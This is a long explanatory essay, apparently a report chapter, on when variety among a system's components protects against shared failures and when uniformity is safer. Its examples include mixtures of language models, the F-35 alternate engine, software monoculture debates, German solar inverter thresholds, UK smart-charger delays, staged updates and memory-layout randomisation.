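The main drawback of variety in teams of AI models is lost performance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, proposed arranging language models in layers, so that each model receives all the answers from the layer before. Their team of openly available models scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following instructions, compared with 57.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni.

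The gain could have come from using different models or just from combining several answers. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* by comparing two setups, one using six answers from the best model in a team and the other using one answer from each of six models. The same model merged the answers in both setups. A judge based on GPT-4 compared the results with reference answers, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won, adjusted for length.

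| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model, one answer | 53.1 |
| Six different models, merged | 59.1 |
| Best model, six answers, merged | 65.7 |

Mixing answers from six models improved on the best model alone, but repeating the best model gave twice the improvement. The six models averaged only 37.3 on their own, so five of the six answers in the mix came from weaker models.

Repeated answers from one model also vary. Answers from different models vary more, but include worse ones. Li and colleagues measured this tradeoff in about 70 teams on each of three tests, covering general knowledge, computer code and mathematics. They estimated that a team's result improved with both the average accuracy of its members and the variety of their answers. On general knowledge, a typical difference in accuracy between teams (one standard deviation) mattered 1.4 times as much as a typical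 difference in variety. The ratio was 1.7 in mathematics and 3.2 on code.

Mixing should therefore work best when the models are almost equally good, but even then the evidence is uneven. On general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.4 per cent and Qwen2 7B scored 66.2. Merging three answers from each gave 70.7 per cent, which was better than merging six from Qwen (69.0) but worse than merging six from Llama (71.3). Another arrangement merged 30 answers from Qwen a few at a time. Adding Llama at the end raised accuracy by about 2 per cent, while adding a model about 5 per cent less accurate than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 per cent.

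These models were small and are now old, but the results from 2026 fit the same pattern. In the test on Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models, which gives the worst model as much weight as the best, did worse than the best single model. Ron and colleagues' voting groups did better than their average member, and all their members had passed 200 tests without an error. Screening out weak members before the vote probably explains part of the difference, though answering legal questions and writing a program are very different tasks.

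All these comparisons measure everyday accuracy, so they estimate U − M and leave out the benefit of variety. In Li and colleagues' experiment, using a mixed team lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. A company that depends on six copies of one model avoids that reduction, but it loses all six at once if the model has a serious hidden fault or its supplier withdraws it. Whether the extra accuracy is worth that risk depends on how often such failures happen and how much they harm the company.

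### The second engine for the F-35

The US Defense Department at first paid to develop two interchangeable engines for the F-35, a single-engine American fighter aircraft. The makers of the two engines, the F135 and the F136, were to compete for orders. The department stopped requesting money for the F136 in its 2007 budget, but Congress kept funding it through 2010, according to *Joint Strike Fighter* (2011) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

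In this case the cost of variety was almost all money, with little or no loss of performance. In 2007 GAO estimated that one engine type would cost $53.4 billion over the life of the programme, and that competition would need a further $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion. By 2010 GAO put the remaining cost of the F135 alone at $62.5 billion, in 2002 dollars, for 2,443 engines and their support. Keeping the F136 would take another $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion, or about $2 million per engine.

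Competition could have offset this cost by lowering prices. GAO calculated that the second engine would pay for itself if competition saved 10.1 to 12.6 per cent. Those percentages imply that competition could affect about $45 billion of the spending. The table uses that figure to show how the second engine's net cost changes with the savings.

| Savings from competition | Net cost, lower estimate | Net cost, higher estimate |
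|---|---|---|
| None | $4.5 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 5% | $2.3 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 10% | about zero | $1.2 billion |
| 15% | −$2.2 billion | −$1.1 billion |

GAO's one precedent was the engine competition for an earlier fighter, the F-16. Air Force data on the first four years of that competition showed projected savings at least as large as those the F-35 would need to offset the cost of a second engine. If the F-35 had matched them, it would have gained protection against a shared engine fault at no net cost.

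Defense officials doubted the savings and, according to GAO, considered the operational risk of relying on one engine supplier low. In early 2010 the department projected that getting the F136 ready to compete in 2017 would cost another $2.9 billion. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* questioned two assumptions behind that figure. The first was that the government would have to buy both engines for four years without competition, when past programmes suggested that a shorter period might be enough. The second was that the government would have to pay for improvements in quality and reliability, when competition might make that funding unnecessary. GAO also reported that the F136's maker later offered to pay for the engine's 2011 and 2012 development itself.

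The F-35 alternate engine programme ended in April 2011. Congress had provided about $2.5 billion for it through 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program*. Critics said the Defense Department had given more weight to immediate budget pressure than to the second engine's long-term merits. This is a common difficulty with variety, because the owner pays for a second class of component years before it can save money or prevent a collapse.

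Engine faults have since grounded the whole F-35 fleet. The Pentagon stopped all flights for about a week in February 2013 after inspectors found a cracked turbine blade, and for nearly two weeks in July 2014 after an engine fire. The risk was therefore real, but a second engine would probably not have helped much in either case. On the department's timetable, competition would not have begun until 2017, so few aircraft would have had the F136 when the groundings happened. Both groundings were also short and came while the fleet was still small. Grounding every F-35 during a war would do far more harm, and the savings from competition don't include the value of avoiding that.

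### When different skills make variety free

Variety can also improve performance, because components with different skills suit varied work better than copies do. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (Artis, Akarca and Achterberg, 2026) proposes a general model of this effect and applies it to species, firms, brain cells and computers. In the model, each kind of work is a point on a circle, and each component, or agent, has a bell-shaped curve of ability around the circle. The centre of the curve is the agent's specialism and the width is its range. Every curve has the same area, so an agent that broadens its range becomes less productive at its specialism.

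The agents also help one another through a network. If w_i(θ) is what agent i produces alone at point θ, and Q_ij is the strength of the link between agents i and j, the whole system produces

W(θ) = Σ_i [w_i(θ) + Σ_{j≠i} Q_ij w_j(θ)]

Demand is another curve on the same circle, and the system meets it if W is high enough at every point. Artis and colleagues use an optimisation method to find the specialisms, ranges and links that best meet a given demand.

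Identical agents do badly when demand has two separate peaks. Each agent has only one centre, so copies can reach both peaks only by spreading themselves thinly, which wastes work between the peaks where nobody wants it. Specialists can each cover one peak. Artis and colleagues derive a "Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity" from many such cases: systems that optimise for performance become more varied, up to a limit set by how varied the demand is.

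The principle depends on a trade-off between range and skill that the model assumes. The production formula also leaves out the cost of designing, certifying or maintaining another type of agent, so it covers U − M but not E. All three researchers work at the London company Callosum and use the principle to recommend redesigning the computer systems that run large AI models, so they may have a commercial interest in the conclusion.

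Li and colleagues' small experiments with three language models, each best at a different subject, support the basic idea. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | General knowledge | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 66.2 | 36.3 | 53.8 |
| Code model | 60.9 | 49.5 | 53.8 |
| Mathematics model | 54.4 | 27.9 | 69.6 |

On a mix of questions from all three subjects, merging six answers from the code model, the best all-rounder, gave an average score of 59.7 per cent. The best blend of models scored 60.0 per cent. Sending each question to the specialist in its subject and merging six of that specialist's answers scored 62.7 per cent. Variety therefore gained three points over using the code model for every question, but only because each question's subject was known.

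### Specialists may have no substitutes

A team of specialists can be more productive than a team of identical generalists, but also more likely to collapse. Suppose a port has to move containers up ramps, along quays and into cold stores, and must close if any of these jobs stops. One vehicle design can do all three jobs adequately. Three specialised designs each do one job much better but can't do the others. If each design has a 2 per cent chance a year of a fault that stops every vehicle of that design, a port using the general design closes in 2 per cent of years. A port using the three specialised designs closes if any of them fails, which happens in 5.9 per cent of years (1 − 0.98³).

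The specialised fleet has only one class for each job, so each job is a monoculture even though the fleet as a whole looks more varied. To protect every job, the port would need two designs for each, or six in all, with enough vehicles of each design to do the job alone. Its chance of closing would then be about 0.12 per cent (3 × 0.02²), but it would pay the fixed costs of a class six times. Two general designs, each with enough vehicles to run the whole port, would lower the chance to 0.04 per cent, and the port would pay fixed costs for only two classes, although each vehicle would be less productive.

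Artis and colleagues count robustness among the benefits of heterogeneity. In their formula, however, losing an agent removes everything it contributed, and the remaining agents can replace that contribution only where their ability curves overlap with the lost agent's. More overlap makes the agents better substitutes for one another but less specialised.

The three language models' abilities overlap considerably. If the general model failed, the code model could take over its questions and get 60.9 per cent right instead of 66.2. Without the mathematics model, accuracy in mathematics would fall from 69.6 to 53.8 per cent, and without the code model, accuracy on code would fall from 49.5 to 36.3. Whether those substitutes are good enough depends on the minimum accuracy users need. The team has a backup for mathematics if users need half of the answers to be right, but not if they need 60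 per cent.

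## When is a uniform system the safer choice?

Adding designs makes a system less safe if one failure is enough to harm it, as in the port with three specialised designs. A computer network that holds secrets is a familiar example.

### When one breach is enough

Suppose a group of hospitals stores its patient records on a network, and a thief who takes over any one computer can copy all of them. Thieves have a 2 per cent chance each year of finding a usable flaw in any given design of computer. If all the computers share one design, the yearly chance of a theft is 2 per cent. With three designs whose flaws are independent, it is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. To bring it back to 2 per cent, the chance of a flaw in each design would have to fall to about 0.7 per cent. These figures are the same however few computers use each design, because a thief needs to take over only one.

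The same rates gave the opposite result for the city's delivery fleet, because deliveries could continue with a third of the vehicles out of service. Many systems face both dangers. Suppose criminals who find a flaw can also lock every computer of that design, and the hospitals need at least two-thirds of their computers to treat patients.

| Chance in a year | One design | Three designs, in equal numbers |
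|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy the records | 2% | 5.9% |
| The hospitals shut down | 2% | 0.12% |

Three designs raise the chance of a theft by 3.9 percentage points and lower the chance of a shutdown by 1.9 points, so they are the better choice only if a shutdown does more than about twice as much harm as a theft.

The advantage of a uniform system depends largely on how far a thief can get after breaking into one computer. If the computers of each of three designs held a separate third of the records, and a thief could not cross from one design to another, thefts would be more frequent but smaller than with a single design. The expected loss would be 2 per cent of the records a year with either arrangement, so uniformity would have no advantage.

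### The debate over Microsoft's dominance

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and other security experts warned that a single virus or worm could strike most of the world's computers at once, because most ran Microsoft's operating systems. They thought the only remedy was to end this monoculture. Geer lost his job over the claim, according to Fisher's *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture* (2004).

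RedMonk's *Monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) objected that a company with two systems has to watch for flaws in both. Schneier later accepted part of the criticism, writing in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two configured by less expert staff. A network is mostly as secure as its weakest component, so adding different components can make it less secure.

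Schneier also thought the original warning had exaggerated how alike computers are. Two machines with the same operating system can have different firewalls, antivirus programs and updates. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of the more than a billion computers it could have reached, or 1 per cent at most. This is good evidence that a nominal monoculture can contain several classes of computer, but it does not show how far a worse worm could spread.

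In a system that needs more than half of its components, such as the two-class delivery fleet, a second class makes collapse more likely. Schneier's remark that two classes are "little better than one" is true of some systems, but it overstates the benefit of a second class in systems like this.

### Which attacks variety stops

In 2007 the US Air Force was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, computer scientists at Cornell University, reported on a workshop that considered whether this was safe. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three kinds. They returned to the subject in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009).

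| Kind of attack | What the attacker exploits | Effect of a uniform system |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a machine | Safer, because experts can prepare one setup for every machine |
| Technology | Programming or design errors | More dangerous, because one error exposes every machine |
| Trust | The access that machines on a network give one another | Safer, because the attacker has fewer kinds of flaw to choose from |

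A uniform system can be much safer against configuration attacks. Suppose 1,000 machines each have their own setup, and each setup has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. The chance that at least one machine is open to attack is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or 63 per cent. If a breach of any machine can harm the network, it would be safer to copy a single setup to every machine, even if that setup had a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, which is fifty times higher. But if it did contain one, all 1,000 machines would be open to attack.

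Trust attacks, in which a criminal who takes over one computer uses it to take over others, can remove the benefit of variety altogether. If such attacks work on hospital computers of any design, hospitals with three designs both lose their records and shut down in 5.9 per cent of years, compared with 2 per cent for hospitals with one design. Birman and Schneider recommended limiting how much the machines on a network trust one another, which helps uniform and varied networks alike.

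Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to adopt uniform desktops because they believed that configuration mistakes were the most common way for attackers to get in. The workshop had no data on this, and they acknowledged that classified data might show otherwise. They also expected attackers to turn to programming errors once configuration mistakes were fixed, so they wanted the Air Force to add some variety back automatically. One method places a program's contents at different memory addresses on each machine. An attack that depends on the usual addresses will then probably crash the program instead of taking control of it. This protects secrets but interrupts service, so it suits a patient records system better than an ambulance dispatch system.

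### Fewer designs to repair, or more designs to break?

The owner of a uniform system can put all testing and repair into one design. Suppose a security team can check and install 60 fixes a month, and each design needs 40. The team can easily keep up with one design, but three would need 120 fixes a month, so its backlog would grow by 60 every month.

This argument became more pressing in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing. The project gives software companies and open-source developers access to an AI model, Mythos, to search important software for flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to a post on the security site Openwall (2026). By October it had more than 29,000 possible flaws but had managed to review only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding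 service for open-source software* (2026). In early November its public ledger listed 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports nearly 12,000 new findings and 15 new fixes since September.

These totals exaggerate how far behind the maintainers are, because most of the findings had not yet passed a human check. Some findings are also of little use. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger also leaves out the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products.

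Some large developers have repaired flaws much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, according to Techzine's *Anthropics Mythos finds 10000 critical software flaws*. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. These cases favour having fewer designs, each with enough skilled people to maintain it. But a widely used design does not always have those people. The backlog is in the open-source projects that Anthropic searched, which underpin much of the Internet.

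AI has not yet removed the shortage of people who can repair software. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, and the flaws were chosen to be difficult.

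Having more designs can be safer because an unrepaired flaw in a single shared design exposes everybody. But AI that makes flaws easier to find can help attackers break several designs as well as one. The next table shows what happens as attackers become more likely to find a usable flaw in any one design. It assumes that the designs' flaws are independent and the three designs are equally common.

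| Chance of a usable flaw in each design | One design: all machines exposed | Three designs: at least one exposed | Three designs: two or more exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% | 2.8% |
| 30% | 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 50% |

Variety works best against rare failures. In a system that can survive the loss of one design in three, using three designs instead of one cuts the risk of system failure seventeenfold when each design has a 2 per cent chance of failing, but by only about 28 per cent when that chance is 30 per cent. At 50 per cent the benefit disappears, and above that, when attackers can usually break each design, three designs are worse than one.

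The value in the first column may also differ between the two systems. If a team can keep the risk to 10 per cent for a single design but only to 30 per cent for each of three designs, the uniform system is less than half as likely to collapse (10 per cent against 21.6 per cent).

None of the 2026 counts compares systems that use one design with systems that use several, so they don't show which effect is larger. VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, which is weak evidence that finding a flaw is still much more common than exploiting one. The backlog strengthens the case for fewer designs in a network that any breach can harm. If a system can survive losing a class of components, another design is worth having only if someone can keep it repaired.

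### Components that have to match

Some uniformity is unavoidable, because components that work together need common rules. Schneier observed that a computer too different from all the others could not be on the Internet at all. But Birman and Schneider treated successful standards as a kind of monoculture, because a weakness in the standard itself exposes every product that follows it.

Whether components should behave alike depends on the task. Two port vehicles that meet on a wide road should follow the same rule, such as keeping left. If they meet at a gap wide enough for only one, they should do different things, because otherwise both will wait or both will go.

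Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested both abilities in language models. They put each of twelve open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour, to each of 16 models 50 times. In the first condition, the models just answered. In the second, the researchers told them they would earn a reward only if another model, answering separately, gave the same answer, and in the third, only if it gave a different one. The researchers also gave the task to 301 people in the United States. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

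| Pair | No reward | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

Copies of the same model did 20 percentage points better than different models when they had to match, and 19 points worse when they had to differ. Some of the matching was deliberate. The models chose 1 about 6 per cent of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79 per cent of the time when they had to match.

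Differing should have been easier than matching, since two players who each pick a letter of the alphabet at random will differ 25 times in 26. But two copies that always give the same answer to the same request will never differ. The models could reason about choosing obscure answers, but copies often chose the same one. Copies of one model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the same answer 93 per cent of the time even when they were rewarded for differing.

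The models could have differed more. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and choose one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12 per cent. Raising the temperature, which makes sampling more random, also helped copies to differ, but it made them worse at matching.

Ballestero and colleagues ran the main experiment in November 2025, on models that answered simple questions without communicating. Designers of real systems can give components a rule for coordinating. If the vehicle with the lower serial number always goes first through a gap, even identical vehicles will do different things, and vehicles from different makers can follow the same rule. The need to coordinate therefore justifies a common rule more often than a common design. For example, separate teams write Ethereum's clients to one specification.

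Components can also be too unequal to share work safely. *The downside of heterogeneity* (Casiraghi, Zingg and Schweitzer, 2021) simulated 100 agents that passed unfinished tasks to one another, preferring those with higher capacity and those they had used before. An agent whose load exceeded its capacity failed permanently, and its tasks went to the others. Almost all the agents survived when their capacities were similar. When capacities varied widely, work piled up on the most capable agents, and in some runs nearly every agent eventually failed.

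This danger comes from unequal capacity, so it would not arise between different designs that can each carry the same load. The agents in the simulation also could not refuse work. A fleet that mixes strong and weak vehicles would need a limit on how much work the strong ones can receive.

### One algorithm for every employer

Hedden and Raghavan give the fullest defence of uniformity in automated decisions, focusing on hiring. They begin with the objection that if all employers use the same algorithm, an applicant it undervalues will never find work.

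Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs does not depend on the number of algorithms. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or many. An applicant who comes second on a shared list loses the first job but gets the next one. If two firms each hire one of three applicants and the rankings are random, each applicant has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether or not the firms share a ranking.

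Shared algorithms might still leave out the same social group everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan find that whether sharing raises this risk depends on what is known about the algorithms. If every possible algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while separate ones may not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one cannot exclude a whole group, but separate ones still can, through an unlucky combination of rankings. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when one algorithm produces every result.

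The reply is convincing where the number of places is fixed, but it does not extend to shared faults in general. The number of obstacles a fleet of vehicles misses can vary, as can the number of computers that fail on a given day. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar exception themselves. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a set mark, more people would get jobs if the firms used separate algorithms than if they shared one.

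A single algorithm may also reduce people's agency, meaning their power to affect their own results, because a rejected applicant may have no second chance to make a better impression. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would take account of new qualifications and experience, and that the chance to try many employers mostly helps people who have the resources to make many applications.

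A single algorithm gives all applicants the same target to manipulate, but when firms use different algorithms, applicants can still manipulate the one used by a chosen firm. Averaging several algorithms makes manipulating any one of them less rewarding. Suppose a trick adds 30 points to an applicant's score on one algorithm out of ten, while real training adds 5 points on all of them. The trick raises the average by 3 points and the training by 5. Averaging helps only if the algorithms have different weaknesses, since a trick that worked on all ten would add 30 points to the average.

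Hedden and Raghavan concede more on information. Separate algorithms together contain more information than a shared one, so they choose better people if the shared algorithm is only as good as each of them. Separate algorithms also explore more. An algorithm that always picks whoever it rates highest may never learn that it has underrated somebody, and using several gives more chances to correct the error. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, in a simple model of repeated choice, a shared pool of experience is eventually more likely to miss the best option than several separate pools are. They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to uniformity.

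They propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the judgements of many. In their simulations of hiring, the true values of 1,000 applicants had a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in each firm's estimates had a standard deviation of 0.5. An ensemble that averaged the firms' estimates chose the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the typical error from 0.5 to about 0.16 (0.5 / √10), and every firm benefits from all ten. In another simulation, with repeated hiring, the ensemble again chose better people than separate algorithms, and its hires provided about as much information about who was best.

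An ensemble can therefore match a varied population in the quality of its decisions, but this does not make it as resilient, because everyone who uses it depends on the same system. If each hiring service is out of action on one day in 100, ten employers with separate services lose as many days on average as ten that share an ensemble, but those that share one all lose the same days. Simultaneous outages do little harm in hiring, which can wait a day, but they would do great harm in a system that directed every ambulance in a city. Hedden and Raghavan's simulations measure the quality of decisions and do not include breakdowns.

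The simulation also favoured the ensemble by assuming that the firms' errors were independent. Hedden and Raghavan call that assumption implausible and cite this as a reason to doubt the benefits of separate algorithms. Correlated errors would also weaken the ensemble's advantage over an ordinary shared algorithm. If the errors of ten algorithms had a correlation of 0.4, averaging them would cut the typical error only to about 0.34.

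Separate owners may also be unwilling to contribute to an ensemble. Hedden and Raghavan argue that competition will keep a shared algorithm from performing too poorly, since a firm with information its rivals lack can hire good people the algorithm has overlooked. But the firm loses that advantage if it shares the information, so the firms with the most to add have a reason to stay out of the ensemble.

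Hedden and Raghavan doubt that an ensemble would always be practical, even with willing owners, because collecting the data and building the models are expensive. Their hardest case is an ensemble of human hiring managers. If 1,000 people each apply to five of 20 firms, the managers make 5,000 assessments. Pooling every manager's opinion of every applicant would require 20,000, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

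## Which differences between components protect at the least cost?

Some differences between components cost almost nothing and don't require a second design. Two identical vehicles that start charging ten minutes apart strain a power supply less than two vehicles from different makers that start together. A difference protects only against faults that depend on what differs, so the designer has to start with a fault and find the cheapest difference that interrupts it.

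The table runs roughly from the cheapest kinds of difference to the most expensive.

| What differs | A shared fault it interrupts | A fault it leaves in place | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | A surge when everything starts at once | Total demand that is too high | Short waits |
| Switching thresholds | Mass disconnection at one reading | A disturbance that passes every threshold | Some components act too early or too late |
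| Other settings | A time limit that fails under heavy load | Bugs in the program | More setups to check |
| Software build | An attack that relies on one memory layout | Errors in the program's logic | Slower running |
| Training data | A gap in one set of records | A misconception found in all the records | More data, or less accurate models |
| Model family | A weakness of one base model | Errors that several families learned from similar data | Often a weaker second model |
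| Supplier | One company's recall or bankruptcy | A part that both suppliers buy from the same factory | Extra contracts, approvals and spares |
| Hardware | A defective motor or chip | A bug in software that runs on both designs | A second design to certify and repair |
| Physical principle | Jamming of satellite navigation, if some vehicles follow magnets in the road | A flood | A second technology, often a worse one |

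The order is approximate. For example, a company that rents its AI models can add a second model family for less than the cost of collecting new training data. Components that differ in an expensive way may still lack the cheaper differences. A port whose vehicles navigate by two different physical principles can still overload its power supply if all the vehicles start charging at 10 p.m.

### German solar inverters at 50.2 hertz

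Germany's solar systems came from many manufacturers but belonged to one class because they shared a setting. Each system has an inverter, which converts the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current. In Europe, the grid's current alternates 50 times a second, or at 50 hertz (Hz). The frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use and falls when they supply less.

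Until 2011, inverters on the low-voltage network had to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was sensible for a single system, because it stopped adding power to a grid that already had too much. But by 2011 there were too many systems for them all to disconnect at once safely. *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi), cites a study by the consulting firm Ecofys, which found that about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power, the output of 9 to 13 large power stations, could shut down abruptly if the grid reached 50.2 Hz in sunshine. The reserves of the connected European grid could make up for at most 3 GW, so the shutdown could have turned a surplus of power into a shortage large enough to cause a blackout.

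Three equal groups of inverters with different thresholds would have limited each loss to 3 GW, the most the reserve could cover. Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (2012) sets sixteen thresholds for Germany, from 50.25 to 51.00 Hz in steps of 0.05 Hz, and requires generating capacity to be spread evenly across them. If all 9 GW followed this pattern, each step would remove about 0.56 GW, less than a fifth of the reserve. Each group that disconnects also reduces the surplus, so the frequency may stop rising before it reaches the next threshold.

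An inverter that disconnects at 50.25 Hz stops selling power sooner than one that disconnects at 51.00 Hz, but its owner loses very little revenue because the grid seldom strays that far from 50 Hz. After disconnecting, the inverter must wait at least 30 seconds before reconnecting, which prevents it from switching on and off repeatedly.

Under the ordinance, inverters should preferably reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises. Technicians staggered the cut-off frequencies only where gradual reduction would have meant replacing the inverter, and made no change where even a new cut-off would have meant replacing it. Gradual reduction is a uniform rule, but it works better than staggering because each inverter makes many small adjustments instead of one large one. Clean Energy Wire reports that grid-friendly behaviour of this kind has been mandatory for new inverters across Europe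 since 2018, and that gradual reduction has already steadied the frequency in some cases.

The refit was expensive because the inverters were already on people's roofs. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German forum for network engineers, estimated that about 315,000 systems needed work, excluding the small ones on family homes. Most needed a visit, because technicians could usually adjust only systems much larger than 100 kilowatts remotely. FNN expected the work to take about three years, at 8,500 to 11,000 systems a month, and to cost €65 million to €175 million. That is about €210 to €560 per system, before the administrative costs of network operators and manufacturers. These estimates predate the work, so Germany may have paid a different amount.

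Technicians worked from a published list that gave the right frequency for each type of inverter. Some SMA and Schüco inverters displayed a channel name instead of their type, so the grid operators had to add those names to the list, according to their page *System Stability Regulation*. By August 2014 the refit had reached 200,000 systems (pv magazine, 2014). The upgrade of some 90,000 medium-sized systems had missed its May deadline because so many network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to take part. Manufacturers could have varied the same setting at the factory for almost nothing.

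Staggering the upper threshold left a similar danger at the lower one. BMWi reports that if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, plants totalling 27 GW of capacity would shut down, just when the grid was short of power. Staggering these cut-offs would have been a poor remedy, because every plant that disconnected would have made the shortage worse. Instead, the amended ordinance required the operators of about 21,000 wind, biomass and other plants to keep them connected down to 47.5 Hz, unless exempt. The refitted solar inverters all share this lower limit too, but a shared threshold does little harm if the system is very unlikely to reach it.

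### Car chargers that wait for a random time

Identical components can also behave differently if each one makes a random choice. British law requires this of electric-car chargers so that they don't all switch on together.

Smart chargers can wait until electricity is plentiful, but the same hours suit all of them. The Department for Transport's *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging* (2021) set out plans for chargers that avoid peak times unless the user chooses otherwise. On weekdays, the peak ends at 10 p.m., so many chargers have a reason to start then.

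Suppose 100,000 chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, start at exactly 10 p.m. The grid must then supply an extra 700 megawatts (MW) at once. If each charger instead waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, demand rises by about 70 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. The average wait of five minutes delays about 0.6 kilowatt-hours of charging per car, and a car that stays plugged in all night still has a full battery by morning.

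The UK's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* set the standard delay at up to 600 seconds and require chargers to be capable of delays of up to 1,800 seconds. The charger sets a new delay each time, to the nearest second. It waits before reducing its rate of charging as well as before increasing it, because a sudden drop in demand can also unbalance the grid. The delay also helps after a power cut, when every charger in the area might otherwise restart as soon as the electricity returned.

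This method doesn't need a schedule for the chargers, and the same owner doesn't always wait longest. But it only slows the surge. In the example, demand still reaches 700 MW by 10.10 p.m., so a grid that can't supply that much will still fail.

An owner who needs to leave soon can cancel the delay. Some companies took this to mean that they could let owners turn it off permanently, according to the UK Government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025). If 30 per cent of the chargers in the example had no delay, 210 MW of demand would still arrive at once. The government therefore proposed in December 2025 that each cancellation should apply to only one charging session, and that electric heating and home batteries should have similar delays. Chargers would still respond immediately to remote commands from a company that controls them, so one mistaken command could switch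 all of that company's chargers at once. The government planned to address this risk through conditions in the companies' licences.

### Updating a fleet in stages

Updating components at different times can also protect a fleet from a bad software update. In a staged update, the operator sends a new version to a few components, watches them for a while and then sends it to more. The fleet runs both versions in the meantime, so a bad update stops only the components that already have it.

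In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows computers all at once instead of in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, by Microsoft's estimate.

The city with 300 delivery vehicles needs 180 of them, so it can lose up to 120. Suppose it updates 15 vehicles first, waits two days, brings the total to 120, waits another two days and then updates the rest. A fault that appears within two days stops only 15 vehicles. If the fault takes three days to appear, the city still has 180 vehicles without the update.

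Staggering the update delays repairs for the rest of the fleet. If the update fixes a fault in the old version, 35 per cent of the vehicles keep that fault for two days and 60 per cent keep it for four. The average wait across the fleet is 3.1 days, or 930 vehicle-days in total.

This delay can do more harm than a bad update would. Suppose one update in 200 stops every vehicle that receives it, always within two days. Updating the whole fleet of 300 at once then stops 1.5 vehicles per update on average, while updating in stages stops 0.075. Staging saves about 1.4 vehicles per update, but if attackers can disable more than about one unrepaired vehicle in 650 each day, the city loses more vehicles by waiting than it saves. This comparison leaves out the extra harm of losing the whole fleet together. An operator can shorten the stages for urgent repairs. Six-hour stages reduce the average wait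 to about nine hours, but the operator then misses any fault that takes more than six hours to appear.

Which vehicles get the update first matters as much as how many do. Fifteen vehicles that work only in a flat district won't reveal a fault in hill braking. Staging also doesn't protect against a bug that is in both the old and new versions, or one triggered by a date months away. Once every vehicle has the update, the whole fleet runs the same software again.

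### Copies with different internal layouts

Software makers can create lasting differences between copies of a program without rewriting it. An automatic tool can load each copy's parts at random memory addresses, shuffle the order of its functions or insert instructions that do nothing, and all the copies still produce the same results. These differences help protect the program because many attacks force it to jump to pieces of its own code that are useful to the attacker, who has to know where those pieces are.

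Randomising the position of code in memory protects better when there are more possible positions. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) attacked a web server on a 32-bit computer, where the position had only 16 random binary digits, or 65,536 possibilities. They broke in by repeated guessing after 216 seconds on average. With 28 random binary digits, guessing at the same speed would take 4,096 times as long, or about ten days.

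An attacker who can read a program's memory doesn't need to guess its layout. In *Just-In-Time Code Reuse* (2013), Snow, Monrose and colleagues used a flaw that exposed Internet Explorer's memory to map the program's layout and build an attack to fit it while the browser was running. Crane, Liebchen and colleagues (2015) designed *Readactor*, a defence that randomises the layout and stops attackers from reading the code.

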